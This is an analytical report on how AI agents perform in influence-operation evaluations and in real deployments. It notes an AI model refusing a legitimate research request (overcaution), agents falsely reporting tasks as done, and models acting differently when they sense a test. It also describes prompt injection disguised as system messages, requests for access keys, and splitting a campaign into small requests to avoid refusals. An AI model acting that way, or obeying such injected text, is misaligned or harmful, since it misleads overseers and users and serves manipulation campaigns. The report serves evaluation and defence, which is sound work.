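Mythos 5.1 earned 92% of the points in the first scenario and 89% in the second. Its lead over the next-best model was 5.5 points in voter suppression and 2.5 in polarisation. The smaller lead is weak evidence by itself, since each score summarises only eight runs and the table doesn't show how much those runs varied. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 swap ranks between the scenarios, but Mythos 5.1 led in both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, rated that model's helpful-only version above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

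The median also doesn't show how poorly the worst runs scored. At least four of Mythos 5.1's eight voter-suppression runs scored 29.5 or more, but one of the others could have failed completely, which would matter to anyone who planned to leave the model unattended for weeks.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on AI risk, has two tiers for harmful manipulation:

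- **Tier 1:** the model can automate more than 50% of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors.
- **Tier 2:** the model can run deceptive operations from end to end, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust by itself, and to change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

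The 10% figure is less precise than it looks, because it depends on what is counted. Suppose a person chooses the goal and the audience and later approves two changes of plan, while the model writes 2,000 posts. The person has taken 4 of 2,004 actions, or 0.2%, but has made most of the important decisions. Counting hours of work would give a different figure.

In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". In September, it said that Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range associated with Tier 2 but called the result inconclusive. The two models scored only 2.5 points apart in the polarisation scenario. Either the Tier 2 range begins between those scores, or Anthropic relied more on the voter-suppression scenario, where the gap was six points. Outsiders would need to know the cut-off score to check which explanation is right.

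Anthropic gave two reasons for calling the result inconclusive: the test appeared to be saturated, and the targets were simulated.

#### Saturation

Thirty-nine days after Anthropic published the harder version of the test, Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum. According to Anthropic, the test therefore no longer clearly distinguishes capability levels near the threshold.

Even on a saturated test, the model did everything it earned points for. Whether a near-perfect score is evidence of Tier 2 depends on how hard the test is. If earning 29 points requires Tier 2 abilities, Mythos 5.1 has them. If a model can earn 29 points without them, the test is too easy for the threshold it was supposed to inform, and even a perfect score could not confirm Tier 2, though a low score could rule it out.

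Mythos 5.1 typically lost about three of 32 points, and how much work a person would have to do also depends on why it lost them. There would be little to fix if the model lost points on minor details that varied from run to run, but a person might have to check every post if the losses always came from invented people contradicting themselves. A breakdown of scores by criterion would distinguish these cases even in a saturated test.

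#### Simulated targets

The second reason is much stronger. Claude models played the users whom the campaign was meant to influence, and Tier 2 depends partly on things that only people can experience, such as coming to trust someone. The test supports some parts of the definition better than others:

| Part of Tier 2 | Evidence from the test |
|---|---|
| Running an operation from end to end | Strong, but only on imitation platforms |
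| Systematic targeting | Some, because one scenario requires the model to find divisions between groups |
| Less than 10% human oversight | Fairly strong, because the model worked alone apart from its orders |
| Building relationships and exploiting trust | Only with simulated users |
| Changing beliefs over a long period without the target noticing | Only with simulated users, over simulated weeks |

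Simulated users might be easier or harder to influence than real ones, so the score could overstate or understate what would happen with people. A Claude model may find another Claude model's writing unusually convincing, just as some model judges favour their own answers. But a model that reads every post carefully may also notice manipulation that a tired person would miss. Anthropic could partly gauge the size of the problem by running the simulated users on a different company's model and checking whether the scores change.

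### Campaigns in simulated populations

Academic researchers have also simulated campaigns. Orlando and colleagues' *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, from October 2025, tested whether agents with a shared goal would coordinate without a person directing them. Some agents promoted a campaign on a simulated network while others acted as ordinary users. In the simplest condition, the campaign agents were told only their goal. In another, they were also told which accounts were on their side, and in a third they discussed strategy and voted on it.

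The researchers measured the agents' behaviour, including how densely they connected to one another, how similar their messages were and how close in time they amplified the same posts. Coordination increased as the agents became more organised, but agents that only knew who their teammates were coordinated nearly as much as those that held discussions and votes. This suggests that a group of agents may not need a person, or even a planning meeting, to act together. The study doesn't show that the coordinated posts would have persuaded anybody.

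#### How IO Factory works

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, went further and measured changes in belief. Their software runs on the OASIS simulator and has three kinds of agent:

- **Civilians** are ordinary simulated users, and the researchers measure only their beliefs.
- **Operators** have public accounts and work for the campaign.
- **The manager** has no public account. It reviews the campaign's progress and sends private guidance to the operators.

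A campaign has ten phases, from preparation to final evaluation. At each step, an agent sees part of the platform and proposes one action, and the software checks whether the current phase allows it.

Every civilian has a number from 0 to 10 for each belief. For example, 10 might mean complete trust in public institutions and 0 complete distrust. When a civilian encounters a post, a model judge rates whether it is relevant to the belief, which side it supports, how persuasive it is and how confident the judge is in that reading. A formula then changes the civilian's number:

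change = *p* × *t* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Here *p* is the post's persuasiveness, *d* is its direction, *t* is the civilian's trust in the post's source, *u* is a weight for that civilian, and *r* is a weight that falls when the civilian sees the same post again. *γ* is the judge's confidence, and *λ*, which the researchers set, is the rate at which this belief can change.

Suppose a civilian's trust in the local council is 6.0, and she sees a post accusing the council of hiding ambulance figures. With invented values of 0.5 for persuasiveness, 0.6 for trust in the source, 0.8 for confidence, 0.1 for *λ*, −1 for direction and 1 for both weights, her trust falls by 0.024 to 5.976. If *r* halves with each repetition, seeing the same post again lowers her trust by another 0.012.

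Olejnik and colleagues ran each simulation with and without the campaign, keeping the same civilians, platform and formula. Their outcome measure, called directional lift, is:

lift = *q* × [(change in average belief with the campaign) − (change without it)]

The sign *q* is +1 if the campaign aims to raise the belief and −1 if it aims to lower it, so a positive lift always means success for the campaign.

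#### What the campaigns achieved

The main experiments had 10,000 civilians, plus 1,000 operators in the campaign condition. All agents ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. In 13 matched pairs of runs, the operators tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. In another 13 pairs, they tried to lower trust in public institutions.

| Campaign's aim | Lift, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Exposures that changed the number | Civilians' posts on the topic at the end |
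|---|---|---|---|
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three results were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain them. They were also small, with the largest at 3.4% of the scale, although there was one operator for every ten civilians and about half the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator. For each belief, the software processed roughly 50 exposures per civilian in the first experiment and 60 in the second.

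The first two campaigns had almost the same effect on belief, but civilians wrote about Russia nearly three times as often as about eating insects. An evaluator who judged campaigns by how much people discussed their subjects would have ranked these two very differently. The campaign against public institutions also spread opinions further apart, with a dispersion of 4.71, compared with 3.87 without the campaign.

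The researchers also ran a simulation with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. That run shows that the software works at this size, but the evidence about belief comes from the smaller experiments.

#### What a change in simulated belief shows

In these simulations, a judge rated some posts and a formula turned the ratings into numbers, so nobody was persuaded in the ordinary sense. Doubling *λ* would have doubled the effect of each exposure and roughly doubled the lift, even if every agent had written the same words. The size of the result therefore depends largely on the settings.

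The direction was not very surprising either, because operators wrote posts supporting one side and the formula moves beliefs towards whichever side a post supports. The campaign could still have failed if the posts had reached few civilians, if the judge had found them irrelevant or weak, or if civilians had written enough on the other side to cancel them out. The positive lift shows that none of this happened. Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

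The campaign runs also added both 1,000 accounts and a manager to guide them, so some or all of the effect might have come from the extra posts on the subject rather than from coordination. Running the same accounts without a manager would help separate the two. When Usman and Williamson held exposure constant in their much smaller simulation, four adversarial accounts had no reliable advantage over one.

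The result also does not show that Gemma 4 31B could run a campaign alone, because the software set which kinds of action each phase allowed and controlled the move from one phase to the next. In Anthropic's test, the model has to do more of this planning itself.

IO Factory is more useful for comparing platforms than for estimating persuasion. A researcher could hold the formula constant, change how the feed ranks posts, and see how many civilians the campaign reaches. The records would also show at what stage a campaign failed, for example whether no civilian saw a post or many saw it but the judge found it weak.

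### Evidence from real people

Experiments with people show that models can change minds in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Adapting the argument to the individual helped much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

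If persuasiveness depends as much on training and instructions as these results suggest, Anthropic's test of a helpful-only model may not show what the same model could do after someone trained it to persuade. Systematic targeting, which Tier 2 requires, may also help a campaign less than the tier's definition implies.

The effects can also last. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 on an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced that belief by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. The model was arguing against a false belief, largely with accurate information, so the result doesn't show that the effects of a deceptive argument would last as long.

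In both studies, people had agreed to take part and gave the model their attention. Most users of a social network scroll past a post or never see it. Suppose a conversation moves people's opinions by ten points on a 100-point scale, but only one in a hundred people who see an account's posts converses with it. If the posts themselves have no effect, the average shift among everyone who saw them is 0.1 points. A model that is very persuasive in a laboratory could therefore achieve little on a platform unless it was also good at starting conversations.

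The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit came closer to real conditions, but it involved human review, and each exchange was about a single opinion. No published experiment has had a model build a relationship with an unsuspecting person over several weeks to change that person's beliefs, and such an experiment would be very hard to justify.

### Refusal and ability

The fully trained Claude models refused both scenarios in every version of the test that Anthropic has described here. In April, they met close to 0% of the criteria. This is good evidence that they won't run a campaign when someone openly describes it as voter suppression. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond if someone hid the purpose or split the request into small pieces.

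For Opus 5, Anthropic introduced 120 simulated conversations in which users gradually push a model towards breaking its election rules. Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90% of these conversations, compared with declining 99.67% of harmful election requests that came in a single message. In one conversation, the user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. The model kept declining, but its replies described how someone could put such a list together.

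Mythos 5.1 also refused about 86% of harmful tasks in a test where it controlled a computer, which included distributing harmful content and large-scale abuse. Anthropic found that it accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 responded worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations. None of these tests involved running a whole campaign, but a person could divide a campaign into requests like these and do the rest by hand. People have tried to use Claude for influence operations, and Anthropic (2026) says it disrupted some of these between December 2025 and August 2026.

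A model might also refuse partly because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 35% of transcripts from general audits of Mythos 5.1's behaviour.

Refusing more often can also block legitimate research. Opus 5 declined to write reactions to a debate from a set of fictional people, on the grounds that someone could use them as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. The concern is reasonable, but a researcher filling a stored feed with invented posts would make almost the same request.

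Even when a developer's released models refuse to run deceptive campaigns, it matters to the developer how well they could run one if they didn't refuse. Someone may get around the refusal training, steal the model or build a similar one without that training. A helpful-only score estimates what would be possible in those cases, and a refusal rate estimates how hard it is to get the released model to do the same things. If Anthropic reported only refusals, Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 would look equally safe, even though their helpful-only scores differ by 11 points in the voter-suppression scenario.

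### Should an inconclusive result count as a crossing?

There is a good case for treating Mythos 5.1 as if it had crossed Tier 2. The results support this on every part of the definition that the test can measure fairly well, and the remaining parts concern effects on people that a simulation can't measure at all. If results like these always count as inconclusive, no model can cross the threshold on this test, however well it performs.

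Anthropic has handled similar uncertainty about chemical and biological weapons more cautiously. Its first threshold for these weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model crosses this threshold, so it treats its recent models as if they do and applies the corresponding safeguards.

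Anthropic could reply that the two risks differ because a biological weapon could kill a very large number of people, while a failed influence campaign may do almost nothing. Stronger restrictions after a false alarm could also block political satire, public health campaigns and research on propaganda. And a threshold loses its meaning if a company declares it crossed whenever the evidence is unclear. The definition requires an ability to change people's beliefs, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.1 can do this through a covert campaign.

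Developers disagree on how to classify the risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and chose to address it through other policies. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

"Inconclusive" accurately describes the Tier 2 evidence as a whole, but it is a poor basis for deciding on safeguards because it combines a fairly clear finding, that the model can operate a campaign on simulated platforms with little help, with an open question about whether people would believe the campaign. Anthropic could report the two separately and base its precautions on the first until it can answer the second. It says it is developing a more realistic test and, in the meantime, strengthening its safeguards, which is part of what crossing Tier 2 would require.

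## What has happened when agents were left to act on their own?

Language model agents have run accounts on public networks since at least 2023. Some of these networks are only for agents, while on others agents post among people who may not know that a model is writing. The agent-only networks are probably less dangerous. They are also easier to study, because researchers can collect millions of posts and know roughly where they came from.

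In a test, the tester writes the instructions and keeps the trajectory, but operators outside tests rarely publish either. Outsiders can see the posts, but often can't tell whether the agent chose an action or was instructed to take it.

### Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a network similar to X on which every account belongs to an agent. A person describes a character, a model expands the description into a life story, and the agent starts posting. According to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), the software repeatedly prompts each agent to choose from a list of actions, such as posting, searching the web, replying, liking and following. Each agent also has a memory of its earlier posts and actions.

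*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares about 1.5 million posts and 6.3 million comments from 65,856 of these agents with 16.1 million posts from 2024 on mastodon.social, Mastodon's largest server. About a quarter of the Mastodon posts came from accounts labelled as bots.

| | Chirper.ai | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of short posts and comments, in tokens | 42.3 | 29.9 (people only) |
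| Posts and comments with emoji | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| Posts and comments that mention another account | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Average share of an account's posts that disclose personal details | 42% | 23% (people only) |
| Clustering of the follow network | 0.095 | 0.149 |
| Accounts in the largest connected group | 76.4% | 26.2% |

"Short" here means up to 80 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The agents wrote more than people did and used far more emoji, much like Nudo and colleagues' agents, which imitated partisan X users.

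Agents often mentioned accounts that didn't exist. Zhu and colleagues checked 232,858 mentions of accounts that weren't in their dataset, and 99.83% of those accounts didn't exist. Their summary applies this percentage to all mentions. This overstates the problem because mentions of agents in the dataset pointed to real accounts. Some of the false names came from formatting errors, such as a missing space after a real name.

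The personal details mostly belonged to invented characters, so disclosing them did little harm. But agents tended to disclose the kinds of information their creators had put in the persona descriptions, including ages, jobs and locations. If an operator puts real details in a description, some of them will probably appear in public.

The last two rows of the table describe who follows whom. Clustering measures how often two accounts that are linked to the same account are also linked to each other. In the largest connected group, every account can reach every other by a chain of follow links. Chirper.ai's agents were broadly connected but clustered less than Mastodon's users. Part of the difference in connection may come from how Zhu and colleagues collected the data. They found more than a third of the agents by tracing links from other agents, which can only turn up connected accounts,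 but took the Mastodon accounts from a public timeline.

#### Abuse without abusive instructions

Automated classifiers rated 1.5% of the agents' posts and comments as harassment, compared with 0.4% for Mastodon's bots. To see whether creators had asked for this, Zhu and colleagues also classified the creators' descriptions of their agents. Of the 55,928 agents whose descriptions weren't abusive, 31% still wrote at least one abusive post or comment. Agents with harmless descriptions wrote 44% of the harassment in the dataset.

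This is fairly good evidence that agents can become abusive without being told to, but it is a poor guide to how often they do. A classifier might not flag the description of a ruthless pirate as abusive, though anyone would expect the pirate to make threats. Creators could also direct their agents to comment on particular posts, so people may have started some of the quarrels. An agent also counted towards the 31% if just one item was flagged. The average agent wrote about 118 posts and comments, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless text would flag about 30% of such agents at least once. Classifier errors probably don't explain the whole result, because on average 4.9% of what these agents wrote was abusive.

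Abusive comments were also more common under abusive posts, where they made up 16.7% of comments on average, compared with 2.0% under other posts. The subject may explain part of this gap, since agents playing along with a violent story might reply violently. But 83% of the abusive comments appeared under posts that weren't abusive, so most weren't responses to abuse in the original post.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

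Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion, invented a private language and declared hostility towards humanity. Some commentators took this as a sign of emerging machine intelligence. Li (2026) concluded in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people had driven most of this behaviour.

Li cites two earlier discoveries that gave reason for doubt. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. Li then used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting by themselves. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, so human involvement should make the timing less regular. Li measured this with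 the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts / average interval

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. Li classified the 9,838 accounts that had at least five posts:

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

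These thresholds probably miss many autonomous agents, because an agent that wakes on schedule may decide not to post. If it posts in a random half of its sessions, its CoV is about 0.71, which Li would count as unclear. Its CoV would fall below 0.5 only if it posted in more than three-quarters of its sessions.

Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the 14-day study. Unless Li left this gap out of the calculation, an agent that posted every four hours for the rest of that time would have a CoV of about 1.02 and would be classified as influenced by a person. The method could also classify an agent as autonomous when a person had scheduled its posts at regular times.

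The shutdown also let Li check the method. When Moltbook reopened, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Owners who were paying close attention would have been the first to return, so the difference supports the link between irregular timing and human involvement. The difference doesn't show that 0.5 and 1.0 are the right cutoffs for dividing the accounts.

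Li's findings on individual accounts are more informative than the percentages. Of six themes that went viral, four began with accounts that posted at irregular times, one came from the platform's own design and one had mixed signs. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, apparently a coordinated bot farm, wrote 32% of all comments during the study. Such farming fell from 32.1% of activity to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

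Even perfectly regular posting times show only that nobody prompted the agent at those moments. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent that calls for the end of humanity every four hours may only be following the persona it was given.

### Hostile instructions in the feed

An agent receives both its instructions and the posts it reads as text, so it may treat a command in a post as an instruction and follow it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

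10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days and used a language model to classify them:

| Category | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Benign | 81.72% |
| Manipulative, such as false urgency or demands for obedience | 12.88% |
| Toxic, such as insults and hate speech | 3.70% |
| Malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal access keys | 1.48% |
| Harmful but not classified further | 0.22% |

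The four harmful categories add up to 18.28%, but most of that is manipulative content, the category in which experts who checked about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often. A single operator may also have inflated the total. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to the same person published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them in one minute. If the model classified all of them as harmful, they made up 17% of the harmful posts.

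The 1.48% figure is more reliable, because a cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts that the model had flagged as malicious. Some contained requests for agents' access keys, and others contained instructions to install untrusted software or run commands on their owners' computers. An agent that read 40 randomly chosen posts from the collection, as many as the nurse's feed contains, would have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one malicious post.

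Hostile instructions may be more common than that category suggests. Of the spam posts, 1,884 contained instructions to upvote posts and follow accounts, which the operator had disguised as system messages. The largest group of similar posts in the malicious category contained only about 200, so the model must have put most of the 1,884 in other categories. Li cites an estimate by Simula Research Laboratory that 2.6% of Moltbook's content contained injected instructions.

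10a Labs measured how often agents were exposed to such posts, but not how often they obeyed them. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 Moltbook agents over nine days, comes closer to measuring obedience. Of the attacks it counted, 31.9% were social engineering, which means tricking or persuading the target, and 3.7% were prompt injection. About one in twenty responses to attacks was compliant, but an agent can agree to something without doing it, or do it without replying. The study also found that adversarial posts received six times as much engagement as normal ones, but bot farms wrote so many of Moltbook's comments that engagement there is a poor measure of what interested the agents.

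*Agents of Chaos* examined what happened to deployed agents between 2 and 22 February 2026. It describes security and privacy failures as serious as the partial takeover of a system, along with attacks that failed. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted this.

### The operation that used Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reported that a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation had used Claude to run more than a hundred social media accounts for its clients. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users on Facebook and X, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025). The operation ran at least four campaigns about politics or business in Europe, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya.

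The operators built the personas and the software that kept track of them, and pushed the political messages their clients wanted. They also specified how the accounts should respond when people accused them of being bots. Claude wrote replies in each persona's voice and language, wrote prompts for image generators, and decided when an account should comment on, like or share a real user's post. Anthropic considered this last role especially new, because operators had mostly used models to write text.

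Claude therefore made many small choices within a campaign that people had designed. This division of labour is relatively well documented, since Anthropic could analyse the operators' conversations with Claude. But the evidence is still one company's account of how people misused its product, and Anthropic didn't establish who was behind the operation.

The case is also a real example of a campaign split into small requests. A model asked only whether one persona should like one post may have little reason to refuse.

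### The campaigns reported in September 2026

US officials and security researchers told the *New York Times* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had run influence campaigns with autonomous agents powered by open Chinese models, which anyone can download and modify (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, 18 September 2026). Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, published false posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse such tasks.

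*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a republished version of the article, adds that the Iranian campaign's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed the accounts. The officials considered the Iranian and Chinese campaigns state-backed and traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

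One of those companies, IntelEye, has confirmed its involvement. It used the Chinese model DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts that responded to posts about Israel's coming election, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek called the activity a safety experiment on how people could abuse poorly protected models, and admitted that the company should have told the platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had found and removed most of the accounts linked to the operation.

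Posting on both sides could have been an experiment or an attempt to inflame the argument. As in Zurich, the explanation matters little to the people who replied to the accounts, because they hadn't agreed to take part.

In all these campaigns, people chose the goals and removed the safeguards. The agents reportedly did the rest with "minimal human interaction", but the evidence for this is mixed:

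- **That the campaigns used AI** is well supported. Meta had reported Iranian and Israeli campaigns in August, though without details, and described AI systems that produced and distributed content with little human intervention.
- **That agents handled every stage** depends mostly on officials who spoke anonymously. They may have seen good evidence, but readers can't examine it.
- **Which decisions the agents made** is unclear. An agent may have picked the journalists to tag, or it may have worked through a list that a person gave it. Only the operators' instructions or the agents' logs would settle this.

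The sources also called the campaigns crude. A follower count isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind, and some of the 80,000 followers may have been fake. Nobody has compared these campaigns with the simulated ones in Anthropic's test.

Agents also don't seem to have become the usual method. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* studied inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, while the number of posts they published halved. The company concluded that these countries weren't widely using agents to create accounts. That doesn't contradict the *Times*, because a few experimental campaigns could easily go unnoticed in such totals. The totals also leave out any fake accounts that analysts didn't recognise.

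### The iLands agents

In September 2026, people began to receive emails from agents looking for work. The agents came from iLands, a start-up that runs a network for agents and people. The writer Ernie Smith reported in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that at least six of them had contacted him in two days, offering to do his research. Koebler reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) that the agents carried out useless tasks and then begged for money.

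The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, had explained the set-up in a statement that Smith reproduced. Each agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. Tokens in this case are a currency for buying computing time, and 1,000 are worth about one dollar. An agent spends about 230 a day on average. When it runs out, it stops until it has more, which the company calls "Deep Rest". Tang wrote that agents publish work, take on tasks and "earn their own living".

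At that rate, an agent that earned nothing would last between 13 and 43 days. Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents (about 0.6%) had run out when Tang wrote, so most weren't in immediate need. Tang also said the company was covering much of the cost.

The operator therefore created the need to earn money, and the agents apparently chose to email strangers, though this second part is less certain. If iLands gave agents an email tool and suggested freelancing, they chose little besides the recipient. The six agents that made the same kind of offer to one writer may have shared an instruction, or they may have reached the same idea separately because they ran on similar models in the same situation, as in Bin Tareaf's naming game.

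There is less evidence about what the agents did on social networks. The moderator of one Mastodon server, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026), wrote that other servers were getting a wave of spam sign-ups and linked to Smith's article. The moderator's own server had avoided the problem because it approves new members individually. The report is second-hand, and it doesn't establish that iLands agents made the sign-ups.

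By 23 October, iLands had counted 77,508 active agents, of which 5,210 had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X at least once. The count excludes searches and failed attempts, and doesn't measure how many of those actions reached people who wanted them. According to the company, at least one approach by email was welcome, when an agent called Pip wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin and received a paid commission.

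No one seems to have intended the iLands agents to harass anybody. Each email was an ordinary offer of work, and an evaluator who read only one trajectory might have marked it as a success. The nuisance arose because thousands of agents had the same incentive and very little to deter them from contacting one more person.

### Which tests measure these harms?

Tests cover some of these harms much better than others:

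| Harm | Example outside tests | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Invented Americans in the Iranian campaign | Anthropic's simulated campaigns | Whether an agent admits to being a bot when someone sincerely asks |
| Harassment | Abuse on Chirper.ai | Nudo and colleagues' toxicity scores | Repeated attacks on one person |
| Spam | iLands emails, Moltbook floods | None | How many unwanted messages an agent sends |
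| Privacy leaks | Requests for access keys on Moltbook | *Got a Secret?* | Leaks about people other than the agent's owner |
| Obeying hostile posts | Disguised instructions on Moltbook | None that plants such posts in a social feed | Whether the agent carries them out |
| Coordination | The campaigns in the *Times* report | Anthropic's campaigns, *IO Factory*, Orlando and colleagues' simulation | Similar behaviour that nobody planned |

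The most direct measurements concern privacy. In Priyanshu and colleagues' imitation of Moltbook, no one asked the agents for secrets, but they were more likely to reveal private information when the previous reply had done so. The real Moltbook also has posts that ask for access keys, which might produce more leaks or make the agents more careful.

A tester could use the same kind of environment to measure how often an agent obeys hostile posts. On the nurse's feed, one reply under post 17 might tell any automated reader to follow a particular account. The tester would run the agent on the feed many times, with and without that instruction, and compare how often it follows the account. No published test appears to do this for agents with social media personas, although it would need only a stored feed with write actions. The follow would be harmless, but an agent that obeys this instruction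 might also obey a more damaging one.

Spam is missing from these tests, partly because of how testers score and set up the runs. Under a rubric, the nurse earns credit for one good reply and may not lose any for nine unnecessary ones. Scores based on engagement counts can even rise when an agent posts more. A strict rate limit on a simulated platform prevents flooding, so the test can't show whether the agent would have flooded the feed without it. Testers could count the messages a task didn't require and report that number beside the task score.

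Toxicity scores can also miss harassment because they rate each message separately. If an agent politely contradicted the same person thirty times a day, every reply would get a low score, but the person might still feel harassed. To detect this, a tester has to look at all the messages one user receives over days or weeks, including those from different agents.

Posing as a person is the hardest of these harms to define, because an agent has to do some of it to stay in character. If another user asks the agent playing the nurse whether it is a bot, current tests of fidelity would probably reward it for denying this, while a test of honesty would count the denial as a failure.

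Most tests of coordination start with agents that share a goal or know who their teammates are. The six emails to Smith may have been sent without any plan. It made little difference to Smith whether the six agents had agreed on a target or each had found it independently, but a test that checks only for communication between agents would miss the second case.
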